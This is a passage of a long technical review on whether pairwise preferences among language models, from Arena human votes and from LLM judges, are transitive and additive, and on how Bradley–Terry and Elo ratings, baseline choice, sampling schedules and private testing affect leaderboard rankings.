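*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives examples of transitivity violations in an early release of Arena votes. The observed win rates among three small models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, violate weak transitivity. Those among RWKV-4-Raven-14B, Alpaca-13B and Dolly-v2-12B violate strong transitivity. One model nevertheless won a majority against every other model in the selection. Violations in observed win rates can arise by chance, so these examples don't establish a cycle in the win probabilities.

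The equation that Bakshi and colleagues fit always produces a consistent order, because a positive multiplier changes the size of a majority but never its direction. The multipliers therefore can't establish a cycle. With their estimates, the equation also satisfies moderate transitivity, because the distances in He and Natenzon's formula satisfy the triangle inequality. The distance between two models is 1/k, where k is the pair's multiplier. It is 1 for unrelated models and about 0.73 for versions of one model, so any two distances add up to more than any other distance.

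Strong transitivity, however, very likely fails for some sets of three models. Suppose an unrelated model X is exactly as strong as Llama 3 8B and wins half of its votes against it. Strong transitivity then requires Llama 3 70B to beat X at least 64.7% of the time, because that is its share against the 8B model. But if Bradley–Terry holds for unrelated pairs, the 70B model should beat X only 60.3% of the time. The same conflict arises for any unrelated model up to about 33 Elo points below the 8B model or up to about 33 points above the 70B model, and a crowded leaderboard probably has several. This is an inference from the fitted strengths, and a direct test would have to use the votes between those particular models.

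In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assume strong transitivity as a principle for modelling Arena votes and concentrate on its linear form. But their extension of the model divides each difference in strength by a spread specific to that pair. This is a case of He and Natenzon's formula, so it guarantees moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity.

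A brief search of preprints found no study that directly tests weak or strong transitivity on Arena votes, or similar human votes on language models, while allowing for sampling noise, though one may exist. The closest thing to indirect evidence comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who found that statistical models designed to represent cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly better than plain Bradley–Terry. Widespread, large cycles should have given those statistical models an advantage, but a few cycles among closely matched language models would not.

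Small cycles are also the hardest to detect. If departures from additivity are typically about 15 Elo points, they can reverse a majority only between models that are about that close. In a cycle of this size, each model might beat the next 52% of the time. An 80% chance of rejecting weak transitivity at the 5% level would then require about 6,000 decisive votes on each of the three pairs. The pairs that Bakshi and colleagues analysed in the 2024 log have about 430 on average. In the September 2024 data that Ameli and colleagues used, only 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs had been compared at all.

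## Do language-model judges produce cycles among models?

An automatic arena replaces human visitors with a language-model judge, which reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. These judges produce a few cycles on single prompts, but the main study of the question found no majority cycle among 20 models after averaging over prompts. In that study, the rankings depended more on which opponent the models faced.

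### One baseline for every model

Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 contests, each over hundreds of prompts. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two widely used automatic benchmarks, instead compare every model with one fixed baseline and rank the models by their win rates against it, which takes only 19 contests.

Suppose a benchmark compares each model only with a baseline, and A wins 45% of its votes while B wins 40%. The benchmark ranks A above B without comparing them directly. Weak transitivity doesn't justify this ranking, because it orders two models only when one beats the baseline and the other loses to it. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the baseline is GPT-4-Turbo. Of the other 19 models, two beat the baseline and 17 lost to it, so weak transitivity would order only 34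 of their 171 pairs. Ordering the rest requires strong transitivity, under which a model that beats another does at least as well against every third model.

Nor can the benchmark test this assumption, because its contests contain no closed loop.

### Cycles on a single prompt

Xu and colleagues therefore ran the missing comparisons on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. They queried the judge four times about each pair of answers, twice with the answers in each order, and averaged the probabilities it assigned to each answer. They counted an average above 0.525 as a win, one below 0.475 as a loss and anything in between as a tie.

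Comparing models A, B and C in pairs gives 27 possible outcomes if each comparison can end in a win, a loss or a tie. Thirteen are rankings, possibly with ties, and the other 14 count as non-transitive, but only two of those are cycles. The remaining 12 involve ties, for example when A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. Consistent preferences can produce this pattern. A judge that gives A 52% against B, B 52% against C and A 54% against C is additive in log-odds, but the count would record a violation if it treated 52% as a tie and 54% as a win.

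An appendix repeats the count without the band for ties, which leaves almost only cycles. The table gives both rates, as percentages of prompts, for four trios of models. The trio with two large gaps is GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B and Mistral-7B, and the one with two small gaps is Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

| Gaps in the trio | GPT-4-Turbo, all violations | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles | GPT-3.5-Turbo, all violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles |
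|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| Large, small | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
| Small, large | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| Small, small | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on at most 23 of the 805 prompts, whereas random choices would produce them on 25%. Its cycles were most common when the models were close in strength. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weaker judge, is more non-transitive, but this conclusion depends on including patterns with ties. If we count only cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo has more than GPT-4-Turbo in two trios of models and fewer in the other two.

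A low rate of cycles doesn't mean that GPT-3.5-Turbo judges well. Xu and colleagues suspect that it falls back on other fixed biases, such as a preference for long answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle.

Their second measure tests additivity by predicting the judge's probability for each pair from the other two pairs under the Bradley–Terry model. It then uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities agree, to compare the prediction with the actual probability. The average divergence is between 0.11 and 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the weaker judge is further from additivity even though it doesn't clearly produce more cycles.

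### Position bias

Judges often favour an answer because it comes first or second in the prompt. In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer. If we choose the order at random for each pair, every contest is then a coin toss, and a quarter of prompts will show a cycle among three models. If we ask in both orders and average, every contest is a tie and there are no cycles.

Averaging also works against milder biases of a simple kind. Suppose the judge's log-odds are the difference in quality d plus a bonus b for the first answer. The average probability over both orders is

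½ [σ(d + b) + σ(d − b)]

where σ is the logistic function. This is above one half exactly when d is positive, whatever the bonus, so no cycle can arise even if the bonus differs from pair to pair. Additivity can still fail. With a bonus of 3 and a quality difference of 2 at each step, the averaged log-odds are 0.54 for A over B and 0.54 for B over C, but 1.86 for A over C.

Xu and colleagues found that with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, averaging over both answer orders gave 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive prompts than picking one order at random. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, averaging gave slightly more. Swapping the order changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts on over 96% of prompts, and averaging turned many of those verdicts into ties.

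In the closest trio, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same three verdicts in both answer orders on 217 prompts, and only one of these showed a cycle. The other 588 prompts contained 22 cycles. Xu and colleagues attribute the violations that remain after switching the answer order to the judge's own criteria, which may work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close. One prompt in 217 is weak evidence for that. But the 22 cycles don't show that position bias caused them either, because close answers make a judge more sensitive to order and also make cycles more likely for other reasons.

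Changing the judge's instructions gives some evidence that unstable verdicts and cycles are separate problems. When GPT-4-Turbo had to explain its reasoning before choosing, the number of prompts with stable verdicts rose from 217 to 301, but cycles also rose, from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria instead left the number of cycles at 23.

### Rankings that change with the baseline

Once Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, none of the 1,140 sets of three models formed a majority cycle. But when they kept only one randomly chosen call per comparison, a cycle appeared in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B.

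They also describe a milder violation. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. If strengths were additive, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. If we treat the prompts as 805 independent votes per pair, the log-odds around this triangle sum to only about 1.5 standard errors from zero, so chance could explain the difference.

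The effect on rankings looks larger. Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, which gave 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. If one baseline puts A above B and another puts B above A, the observed win rates violate strong transitivity. But noise can cause such reversals between models of similar strength, and exact rank is a strict measure, because one model that climbs ten places moves ten others down a place each. A fair comparison would use verdicts simulated from additive strengths, but the paper doesn't report one.

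Some baselines also give worse rankings because many of their votes are uninformative. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models as baselines on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, with five judges and about 866,000 comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the ranking from the best baseline, Gemma 3 27B, ordered five of the 231 model pairs differently from the ranking based on all the comparisons, while the ranking from the worst, o3, differed on 21.

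OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set, beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts can't distinguish the other models when o3 is the baseline. The weakest models made poor baselines for the same reason, and mid-strength models made the best ones. This would happen even if strengths were perfectly additive, so baseline dependence alone isn't evidence of non-transitivity. The dependence isn't always severe. When *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, changed its baseline to Claude Opus 4.1, win rates shifted but rankings stayed largely stable.

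### Round robins and Swim tournaments

Xu and colleagues recommend a round robin, in which every model is compared with every other, followed by a Bradley–Terry fit. They checked the result against Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking from September 2024.

| Ranking method | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% |
| Fixed baseline, length-controlled | 95.0% | 82.1% |
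| Round robin, length-controlled | 96.4% | 86.3% |

Both columns are rank correlations, and Kendall's can be converted into the number of model pairs that two rankings order differently. With length control, the fixed-baseline ranking orders about 17 of the 190 pairs differently from Chatbot Arena, and the round-robin ranking about 13. Length control, which corrects for the judge's preference for long answers, has a much larger effect than switching to a round robin. It reduces the fixed baseline's differences from 35 pairs to 17.

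It is also unclear how much of the four-pair gain comes from handling non-transitivity. In the round robin, each model faces 19 opponents instead of one, so its rating uses 19 times as many comparisons, which alone should improve the ranking. A fairer test would give the fixed-baseline method the same number of comparisons by using more prompts.

The Bradley–Terry fit itself doesn't remove cycles. When every pair of models meets equally often, it ranks them by total wins, as a simple average win rate would. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 60% of the votes, all three get the same rating and the fit predicts 50% for every pair. Averaging over many opponents makes a ranking less dependent on any one of them, but the ranking doesn't show that the cycle exists.

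Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries by eight systems, then removed the cycles by reversing the fewest verdicts that would leave a consistent order. Compared with the Bradley–Terry ranking, the resulting ranking agreed with human ratings on one more of the 28 pairs of systems for one judge, one fewer for another, and the same number for the other two. Ranking by win rate agreed with human ratings as well as Bradley–Terry did for every judge.

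A round robin requires a contest between every pair of models, so Xu and colleagues also propose the Swim tournament (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking), which requires fewer. A new model first plays a random model already on the leaderboard, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives it a provisional rating. It then repeatedly plays the closest-rated opponent it hasn't met, and the fit updates its rating after each contest. Joining a leaderboard of 19 takes five contests instead of 19, and building a leaderboard of 20 from scratch takes 65 instead of 190.

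Without length control, Swim agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin did, and better than the fixed baseline. Swim relies more on additivity than a round robin does, because it uses the fit to estimate results for the 125 pairs it doesn't compare. But its 65 contests contain 46 independent loops, so one can still test that assumption.

### Newer judges

Later studies mostly find that strict cycles are rare and that ties account for most transitivity violations. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports that most of the violations it found came from ties. The clearest evidence is in *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), where six judges, including GPT-5.4 mini and nano, compared school texts and student essays in both orders. The study counted a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. The rate of strict cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts, while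 between 3.6% and 29.3% of all groups of three texts had two tied pairs and one untied pair.

Treating changed verdicts as ties rules out many cycles by definition, so the finding of zero cycles applies only to verdicts that stay the same when the order changes. The texts also differed widely in quality, whereas the models at the top of a leaderboard may be close. Still, the result is consistent with the single cycle found among GPT-4-Turbo's 217 stable prompts.

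Brocai and Becker also show that a judge's rate of transitivity violations is a poor indicator of the quality of its ranking. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict in both orders only 22% of the time and violated transitivity in 27% of sets of three. GPT-5.4 nano had less than half as many violations, but its ranking correlated with the human one only slightly better than Gemma's did (0.69 against 0.68). Most of Gemma's inconsistent verdicts were on texts of similar quality, where mistakes have little effect on the ranking.

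Studies that count cycles without this treatment of ties find more of them. Gupta and Kumar report that 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed cycles when their judges assessed coherence. They warn that these low averages hide a wider problem, because between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. But each document has 56 sets of three, so cycles scattered at random at a rate of 0.8% would appear in about 36% of documents. Llama 3.1 70B, the judge with that rate, produced cycles in 33%. Mistral Small's cycles did cluster, with 17 in a single document. The judges answered an odd number of times per pair (three), so the two orders of presentation can't have been balanced, and position bias may have contributed to the cycles.

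Newer judges aren't always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) had models judge long answers to questions and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. These rates exclude sets of three answers in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, so they are higher than rates over all sets would be.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges on sets of six answers. In the hard sets, all six came from the same model. Even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of hard cases. People did no better. In complex tasks, they changed their verdict on about a third of pairs when the answers were shown in a different order. Feng and colleagues suggest that judges use different criteria for different pairs. When judges wrote their own criteria first, order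 effects fell by 16% and departures from a consistent ranking fell by 11%. This supports the explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained.

None of these studies counts majority cycles among models under the leading judges of October 2026. Don-Yehiya and colleagues have published all the verdicts from their round robins, so anyone could count such cycles for 22 models and five judges.

### What happens when a third answer appears?

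Experimenters can also use automatic judges to test Luce's choice axiom itself, by offering them three answers. Bakshi and colleagues had eight models answer 200 Arena prompts and collected 138,400 judgments from four judges: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 nano, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The models included four pairs of near-copies, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B.

Each test used answers from three models. The first two were S and an unrelated model, T. The third was either a near-copy of S or an unrelated model about as strong as the near-copy. Under Luce's axiom, the odds of judges choosing T over S should be the same in both cases. If judges treat near-copies as interchangeable, the near-copy should take votes mainly from S, which would raise the odds of T over S.

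Adding a near-copy of S raised the log-odds of T over S for all four judges, by 0.10 on average (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). If all three models are equally strong, a shift of 0.10 gives T about 35.6% of the votes and S and its near-copy 32.2% each. Compared with an even contest between S and T, the near-copy has taken 17.8 percentage points from S and 14.4 from T. It therefore takes its votes mostly from its twin, as Bakshi and colleagues conclude, but only by a small margin. In Debreu's example of the recordings, the shift would be 0.69.

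Pooling over prompts may explain much of this small effect. Suppose two near-copies always beat T on half the prompts and always lose to it on the other half. T then gets half of all votes and each near-copy gets a quarter, even if the judge follows Luce's axiom on every prompt. Near-copies did tend to succeed on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35 for versions of one model, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models.

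When Bakshi and colleagues compared the odds within each prompt, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The shift was 0.12 for both GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with intervals above zero, but slightly negative and uncertain for the other two judges. Some judges may therefore treat near-copies differently within a prompt, but the interval for all four together includes zero.

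### Is the judge inconsistent, or do the models differ by prompt?

A cycle on one prompt involves three fixed texts, so it reflects how the judge compares them. Another judge may rank the same texts consistently. In Gupta and Kumar's data, the rate of cycles in coherence comparisons varied fivefold between judges given the same summaries.

Unlike a cycle on a single prompt, a cycle among models pools many prompts, so it can appear even if the judge is consistent on every prompt. Each prompt acts like a voter in Condorcet's paradox. If the judge ranks the models differently on coding prompts, letters and history questions, the models can form a majority cycle. Departures from additivity can arise in the same way. Xu and colleagues attribute the inconsistencies between models to non-transitive verdicts on single prompts, but they don't rule out that pooling different rankings produced them.

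To check whether inconsistent verdicts on single prompts explain a departure from transitivity, an analyst could drop every prompt on which the judge's verdicts form a cycle and repeat the test on the rest. If the departure remains, those inconsistencies can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the test with a second judge on the same answers would then show whether the pattern depends on the first judge's preferences.

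## What does a rating report when strengths are not additive?

A Bradley–Terry fit returns a rating for every model even when no set of strengths can reproduce the win probabilities. Xing proves that when the log-odds are small, the fitted strengths are close to the weighted least-squares strengths from the Hodge decomposition. The ratings reflect the part of the log-odds that differences in strength can represent and omit the cyclic component.

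Each pair's weight in this calculation is its share of the votes. If strengths are additive, the weights don't matter with enough votes, because any schedule of comparisons that connects the models leads to the same strengths. If they aren't, two sites could show the same models to the same voters, pair the models in different proportions, and publish different ratings.

### How a fit can reverse a majority

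In an example from Xing, the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B, 0.4 for A over C and 2.0 for B over C. A therefore wins 60% of its votes against each of the others, and B wins 88% of its votes against C. The majority vote in every pair agrees with the order A, B, C, but if each pair gets the same number of votes, B gets the highest fitted rating.

We can confirm this without fitting anything, because Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins when all pairs meet equally often. With 100 votes per pair, A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, or 120 in all. B wins 40 against A and 88 against C, or 128. The exact fit gives strengths of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B leads A by about 21 Elo points. (The least-squares approximation gives 1.07 and 1.33, which exaggerates B's lead because a log-odds of 2.0 isn't small.)

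| Pair | Actual win probability | Win probability from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

More votes would only increase the statistical confidence in B's top ranking. B belongs on top in the sense that it wins 64% of its votes on average, while A wins 60%. But B's higher rating does not predict that B would beat A.

Strong transitivity would rule out such a reversal on a balanced schedule, because A would do at least as well as B against every other model and so couldn't have fewer wins in total.

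The violation in this example is very large by Arena's standards. Xing derives the log-odds from true values of 2, 1 and 0 by assuming that voters judge some pairs far more attentively than others, which makes votes between B and C ten times as decisive as votes between A and C. In Bakshi and colleagues' main analysis of the 2024 Arena votes, the largest multiplier was 1.37. But a much smaller violation can reverse the ranking of two closely matched models. If A won only 51% of its votes against B, B would overtake it by doing about 14 Elo points better against C than A does.

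### Ratings depend on the schedule

In Xing's example, changing how often B meets C is enough to change the ranking, even though the win probabilities are the same in every row of this table.

| Votes between B and C, relative to each other pair | Leader | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as many | A | 25 |
| Equally many | B | 21 |
| Four times as many | B | 60 |

The leader changes when B and C meet about 54% as often as the other pairs. Leaving out a pair has larger effects. If A and B never met, their ratings would depend on their results against C, and B would lead by 278 points. If A and C never met, A would lead B by 69 points.

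The ranking also depends on which models are included. Suppose a fourth model, D, is added and loses to A 80% of the time and to B 60% of the time. With 100 votes per pair, A now has 200 wins and B has 188, so A moves back above B, although their head-to-head results have not changed.

Chiang and colleagues define a model's score as the one that would best fit the votes if every pair were equally likely to appear. Because some pairs appear more often than others, they weight each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of appearing. If a site shows one pair a quarter as often as another, each vote on the rarer pair counts four times as much.

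Arena (2026) still says in its leaderboard policy that reweighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena uses. LMArena made the same claim in an earlier version of the policy, when models with higher or more uncertain scores were more likely to appear. Sampling is now typically uniform, with extra battles for new and leading models.

The claim holds if the aim is to estimate the ratings that a uniform schedule would produce. In the example, those ratings put B above A, so reweighting reproduces the reversal. Reweighting also can't supply results for pairs of models that have never been compared, and the ratings it estimates still change when models join or leave.

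### Uneven sampling and retired models on Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published the best-known audit of Arena's schedule, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They acknowledge that most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They combined data on two million battles and examined 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

They found large differences in how often models appeared. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles in a day, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. They also counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, regardless of who makes them, to improve users' experience, and promised to mark retired models explicitly.

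Retirement is harder to correct for than uneven sampling, because the prompts change after a model leaves. The share of prompts in Russian, for instance, rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated retirement with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. The first 1,000 battles came mainly from the first task and the next 1,000 increasingly from the second. When D retired halfway through, the final ranking of all four models differed from the ranking when D stayed.

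Reweighting the pairs wouldn't fix this, because D wasn't in any battles on the later prompts. Singh and colleagues describe the problem as a failure of transitivity, but it would arise even if strengths were additive on each task. They also chose win probabilities that reverse between tasks, so their simulation shows that retiring a model can scramble a ranking, but not how much this has happened on Arena. The ranking they treat as correct, with D present throughout, also depends on how many battles come from each task.

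Another simulation restricted which of seven models could be compared with each other, and the fitted ranking misplaced four of them. The simulated strengths were additive, so this shows how sparse data can distort a ranking. The schedule dependence described above is a different problem because it would remain even with unlimited votes.

### Private testing

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models who had made them, and identified 27 that Meta was testing before it released Llama 4. A developer that tests many variants and releases the highest-scoring one benefits from luck as well as quality, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

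How much luck adds to a rating is disputed. Singh and colleagues give two figures from their simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, points out that the simulation draws scores from a normal curve, so its result depends on the spread Singh and colleagues chose. In its own simulation of identical models, Arena found a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

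A rough calculation supports Arena. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-rated of 50 identical models would be rated too high by an average of 2.2 standard errors, or about 14 points.

Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlap. With errors of that size, a developer who kept the better of two identical entries would gain about 6 points on average. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097.

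This kind of luck fades as new votes come in after the release. Arena committed to labeling a model's score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes if its developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. Arena also argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, which is reasonable if a single strength explains every comparison. But a developer who tested A and B from Xing's example would release B even though voters prefer A head to head, and fresh votes would not correct that choice. Fresh votes also would not reveal the scores of the variants the developer discarded. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, considers those scores a valuable signal that the policy hides.

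A model can also rise in the ratings by fitting the kind of prompts Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the size of the gain may not carry over to human votes.

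### Elo ratings drift

Elo ratings are no more reliable than a Bradley–Terry fit when strengths aren't additive. A model's Elo rating stops drifting, on average, when the model wins as often as the ratings predict, and Bradley–Terry strengths satisfy the same condition. If the update steps are small, Elo ratings therefore stay close to the Bradley–Terry fit for the site's recent schedule of matchups.

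If that schedule changes, the ratings move even though no model has changed. If a site shows only A against B for a while, A's lead drifts towards 69 points. If it then shows A and B only against C, the ratings drift until B leads by 278 points.

In 2023, Quentin Bertrand, Wojciech Czarnecki and Gauthier Gidel showed that Elo can fail to recover the right order even in simple games where, as here, the majorities form no cycles. In practice, noise is often the more immediate problem. Bakshi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boubdir and colleagues that found Elo ratings least reliable for comparing models of similar strength.

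### Models with more than one number

Bertrand and his co-authors proposed giving each player two scores instead of one. In the simplest form,

logit P(A,B) = u_A v_B − u_B v_A

This is called a disc. If v is 1 for every model, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. If every v is positive, the right-hand side equals v_A v_B (u_A/v_A − u_B/v_B), so the ratio u/v gives the order of the models and the product v_A v_B is the pair's decisiveness. If some values of v are positive and others negative, majority cycles are possible.

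A disc reproduces all three log-odds in Xing's example if u is 0.4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C, and v is 0.2, 2 and 1. The ratios u/v are then 2, 1 and 0, so A comes first. This exact fit is unremarkable, because one disc can fit any three models. For larger leaderboards, the disc decomposition writes the log-odds as a sum of discs, and K models never need more than K/2 of them.

The blade-chest model, which Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims introduced in 2016, has the same structure. Each contestant has a list of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for defence (the chest). A's advantage over B is how well A's blade suits B's chest, minus how well B's blade suits A's chest. With one number in each list, the model is a single disc. The general preference model (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is also a sum of discs, but a neural network computes each answer's numbers from its text, so the model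 can compare answers that were not in its training data.

Other models keep one strength per AI model and add something about the pair:

| Model | What it adds to one strength per model | Can it represent a majority cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Factored covariance | About four numbers per model, which set how much each pair's difference fluctuates | No |
| Lineage correction | One multiplier for each kind of related pair | No |
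| Intransitive Bradley–Terry | A cyclic term for each independent loop | Yes |

Ameli and colleagues use the factored covariance to set the spread of each pair. The intransitive model, which Okahara and colleagues extended in 2026, adds the cyclic component of the Hodge decomposition to the Bradley–Terry equation. With 50 models, this can add 1,176 terms, so a prior distribution pulls them towards zero unless the votes clearly support them.

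Making the model more flexible makes the strengths harder to determine. Xing proves that if every pair may have its own multiplier, any strengths that agree with the majorities can fit the win probabilities exactly. In the example, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as 100, 1 and 0. If each pair may also have a fixed bias towards one side, any strengths will fit, including ones that put C first. More votes can't determine which strengths are right, so an analyst has to use outside information, such as which models belong to the same family.

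### Do richer models predict votes better?

Bakshi and colleagues compared several of these statistical models with plain Bradley–Terry on held-out votes. They ran three tests, which held out a random fifth of the votes, all votes on a fifth of the pairs, and later votes, respectively. All the statistical models allowed for ties and for some AI models tying more often than others.

The measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a statistical model gave to the actual result. Plain Bradley–Terry had a log loss of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of a natural-log unit) per vote. Assigning a probability of one third each to a win, a loss and a tie would give 1,099, so even good ratings do little to predict a single vote.

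The flexible models hardly improved on this. The factored covariance model, a general preference model with four numbers per AI model, and a model with a multiplier for every pair gained at most 0.2 millinats per vote overall, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs absent from their training data.

A correction with six parameters did better. For each of the three kinds of related pair, it adds one multiplier for decisiveness and one for the tendency to tie. These are its gains on the 2024 votes, in millinats per vote:

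| Held-out votes | All votes | Votes between related models |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.96 | 6.6 |
| Unseen pairs | 1.13 | 8.4 |
| Later votes | 0.58 | 11.2 |

Most of this gain comes from ties. On the random votes, the tie parameters alone produced 0.91 of the 0.96. The decisiveness parameters alone produced gains of 0.29 on votes between related models and 0.22 on unseen pairs, both clearly above zero, but no detectable gain on later votes.

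When Bakshi and colleagues added the same six parameters to the factored covariance model, it matched the simple correction on the 2024 votes. The improvement therefore comes from the information about families, which the factored model could not learn from votes alone.

As an alternative to family labels, Bakshi and colleagues scored how alike two models' answers are in wording, length and formatting, and used these scores to predict both decisiveness and ties. This similarity correction takes four parameters without formatting and six with it. In the 2025 release, votes were about 12% more decisive for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and family labels added almost nothing once similarity was included. In the 2024 data, the labels still helped. The similarity correction beat the family labels on every test in the 2025 release, but Bakshi and colleagues had chosen its features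 using the same data.

### An inconclusive test on new releases

A correction is most useful if it carries over to models that nobody has compared yet. To test whether theirs does, Bakshi and colleagues estimated the family multipliers on the 2024 votes and kept them unchanged for the 2025 release. They then fitted strengths using only the 2025 votes between unrelated models, and predicted the votes between related ones. They fixed the procedure before running it, although they had already analysed both datasets.

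Neither result establishes that the frozen correction improved the predicted win odds, since both intervals include zero. The estimated gain was 0.14 millinats per vote, with a 95% interval from −2.92 to 1.68. When ties were included, it was 9.7 millinats per vote, with an interval from −0.5 to 19.3.

They also don't show that the effect has gone away. Related models in these data are typically about half a unit of log-odds apart, and widening that gap by 10% changes the win rate by only about one percentage point. By the one-eighth rule, the correction would then improve the fit by about 0.3 millinats per vote, far less than the width of the interval.

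The frozen multipliers may also have been too large. In this test and three similar ones within the 2024 data, actual log-odds between related models were 1.03 to 1.11 times what plain ratings predicted. When the predictions included the frozen family multipliers, actual log-odds were 0.88 to 0.95 times the predicted values, so the correction made the predicted contests too lopsided.

### Stable ranks, inaccurate odds

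The family correction barely changes the leaderboard. On the 2024 votes, the corrected ratings had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the plain ones. Ratings changed by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most, no model moved more than three places, and no two sibling models swapped order. About 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so the votes that the correction affects have little influence on the ratings.

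A rank correlation over 129 models can stay high even if closely rated models swap places, because most of the models are far apart. The 8-point maximum is more informative, and it is smaller than the 13-point interval around the rating in the earlier sample leaderboard. On the 2025 votes, however, the similarity correction moved some models by up to 21 points, mostly those whose answers were unlike other models' answers. A shift of that size is enough to change a model's rank where ratings are close together.

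These comparisons also cover only the violations that the corrections can represent, and they don't show that the ranks would stay the same with different prompts or opponents. But the flexible models could have represented many other patterns and still didn't predict better, which suggests that Arena votes contain no other large, stable patterns. I think the failures of additivity found so far are unlikely to change the ranks on these leaderboards much.

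Ratings are less reliable for the odds between related models. On held-out votes from 2024, the log-odds between such models were about 9% larger than plain ratings predicted. At that size, a predicted win rate of 60% becomes about 61%, a difference few users would notice. The error is larger for some pairs, such as Llama 3 70B and 8B.

A developer deciding whether to replace an old version with a new one can avoid the problem by comparing the two directly. In simulations that Bakshi and colleagues based on their fitted model, about 260 decisive votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, and 3,000 were enough to estimate it to within 0.9. When the votes instead compared the new version with unrelated opponents, the win rate implied by plain ratings stayed about 2.5 points off, however many votes there were.

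## Do violations show several traits, and does their absence show one?

Neither failing a test nor passing all of them shows whether AI models differ in one trait or several. Transitivity and additivity are conditions on pooled win probabilities, and very different groups of voters can produce the same probabilities.

### Several traits that pass every test

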